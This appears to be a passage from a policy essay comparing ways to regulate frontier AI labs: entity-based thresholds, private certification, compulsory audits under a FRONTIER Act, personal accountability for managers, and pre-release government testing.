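Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI companies rather than particular models. They give the example of covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A threshold based on the computing power used to train a model goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics, although it had probably used too little computing power to count as a frontier model under the rules California was then considering. Some dangers, such as the theft of an algorithm or an employee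 sabotaging the lab's security, also don't come from any one model.

Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the split would be obvious.

They don't endorse specific duties, but the options they mention include a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. The scheme tested above is also a form of company regulation, but it goes further by having that officer report to someone outside the company as well and by making other managers personally accountable for ignoring her. Personal accountability matters because a company can treat a fine as a business expense. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lab that ignored an emergency order could pay up to $10 million per violation per day. A single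 violation lasting 45 days could therefore cost up to $450 million, or about 0.03% of the valuation Anthropic was seeking. A chief executive might rather have the company pay that than be barred from the industry himself. He would fear the bill's prison sentences more than either, but they apply only if he wilfully breaks an existing order.

Private auditors could do much of the detailed checking. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting private bodies, supervised by the government, certify labs that volunteer. Certified labs would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies would compete, so the government could see which methods worked. The FRONTIER Act would instead make auditing compulsory for the largest labs. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it the most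 promising legislative proposal so far, partly because auditors can update their methods without waiting for Congress.

The obvious weakness is that the labs pay the auditors. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, warns that the auditors could become rubber stamps. The FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke an auditor's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, but would also protect auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

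The scheme is weakest at detecting a dangerous model that a lab keeps to itself, so auditors would improve it most by finding such models. Power over managers would also give the auditors' findings more force. An auditor could see from the written responsibilities who has to fix a problem, and a manager who misled the auditor would risk her career. This power would be harder to enforce under Ball's voluntary system, since a lab could leave the system in order to keep a barred founder. But the law could make a lab that did so give up its protection from lawsuits.

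Sexton prefers compulsory checks before a model's release, and points out that the FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to decide in advance whether to block a release. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Of these approaches, only requiring approval for each model is designed to stop every unsafe release. It would have held back the hospital-hacking model even if the chief executive didn't care about his career.

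The power depends heavily on the testers. Sexton puts the budget of the government's testing centre, CAISI, at $15 million and thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. He also concedes that agencies can be slow and that a president could use the power for reasons other than safety. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 followed a tip from another company, and Sexton doubts that officials would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way, though he considers it similarly capable.

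Approval also works best when a model stays the same, but Ball notes that labs update theirs almost weekly. A regulator can't repeat a full review every week, so the lab's managers will decide which changes are big enough to report and what the testers see. Power over managers gives them a personal reason to report honestly between reviews. It helps much less when a lab's tests are badly designed, because an honest manager could then report wrong results in good faith.
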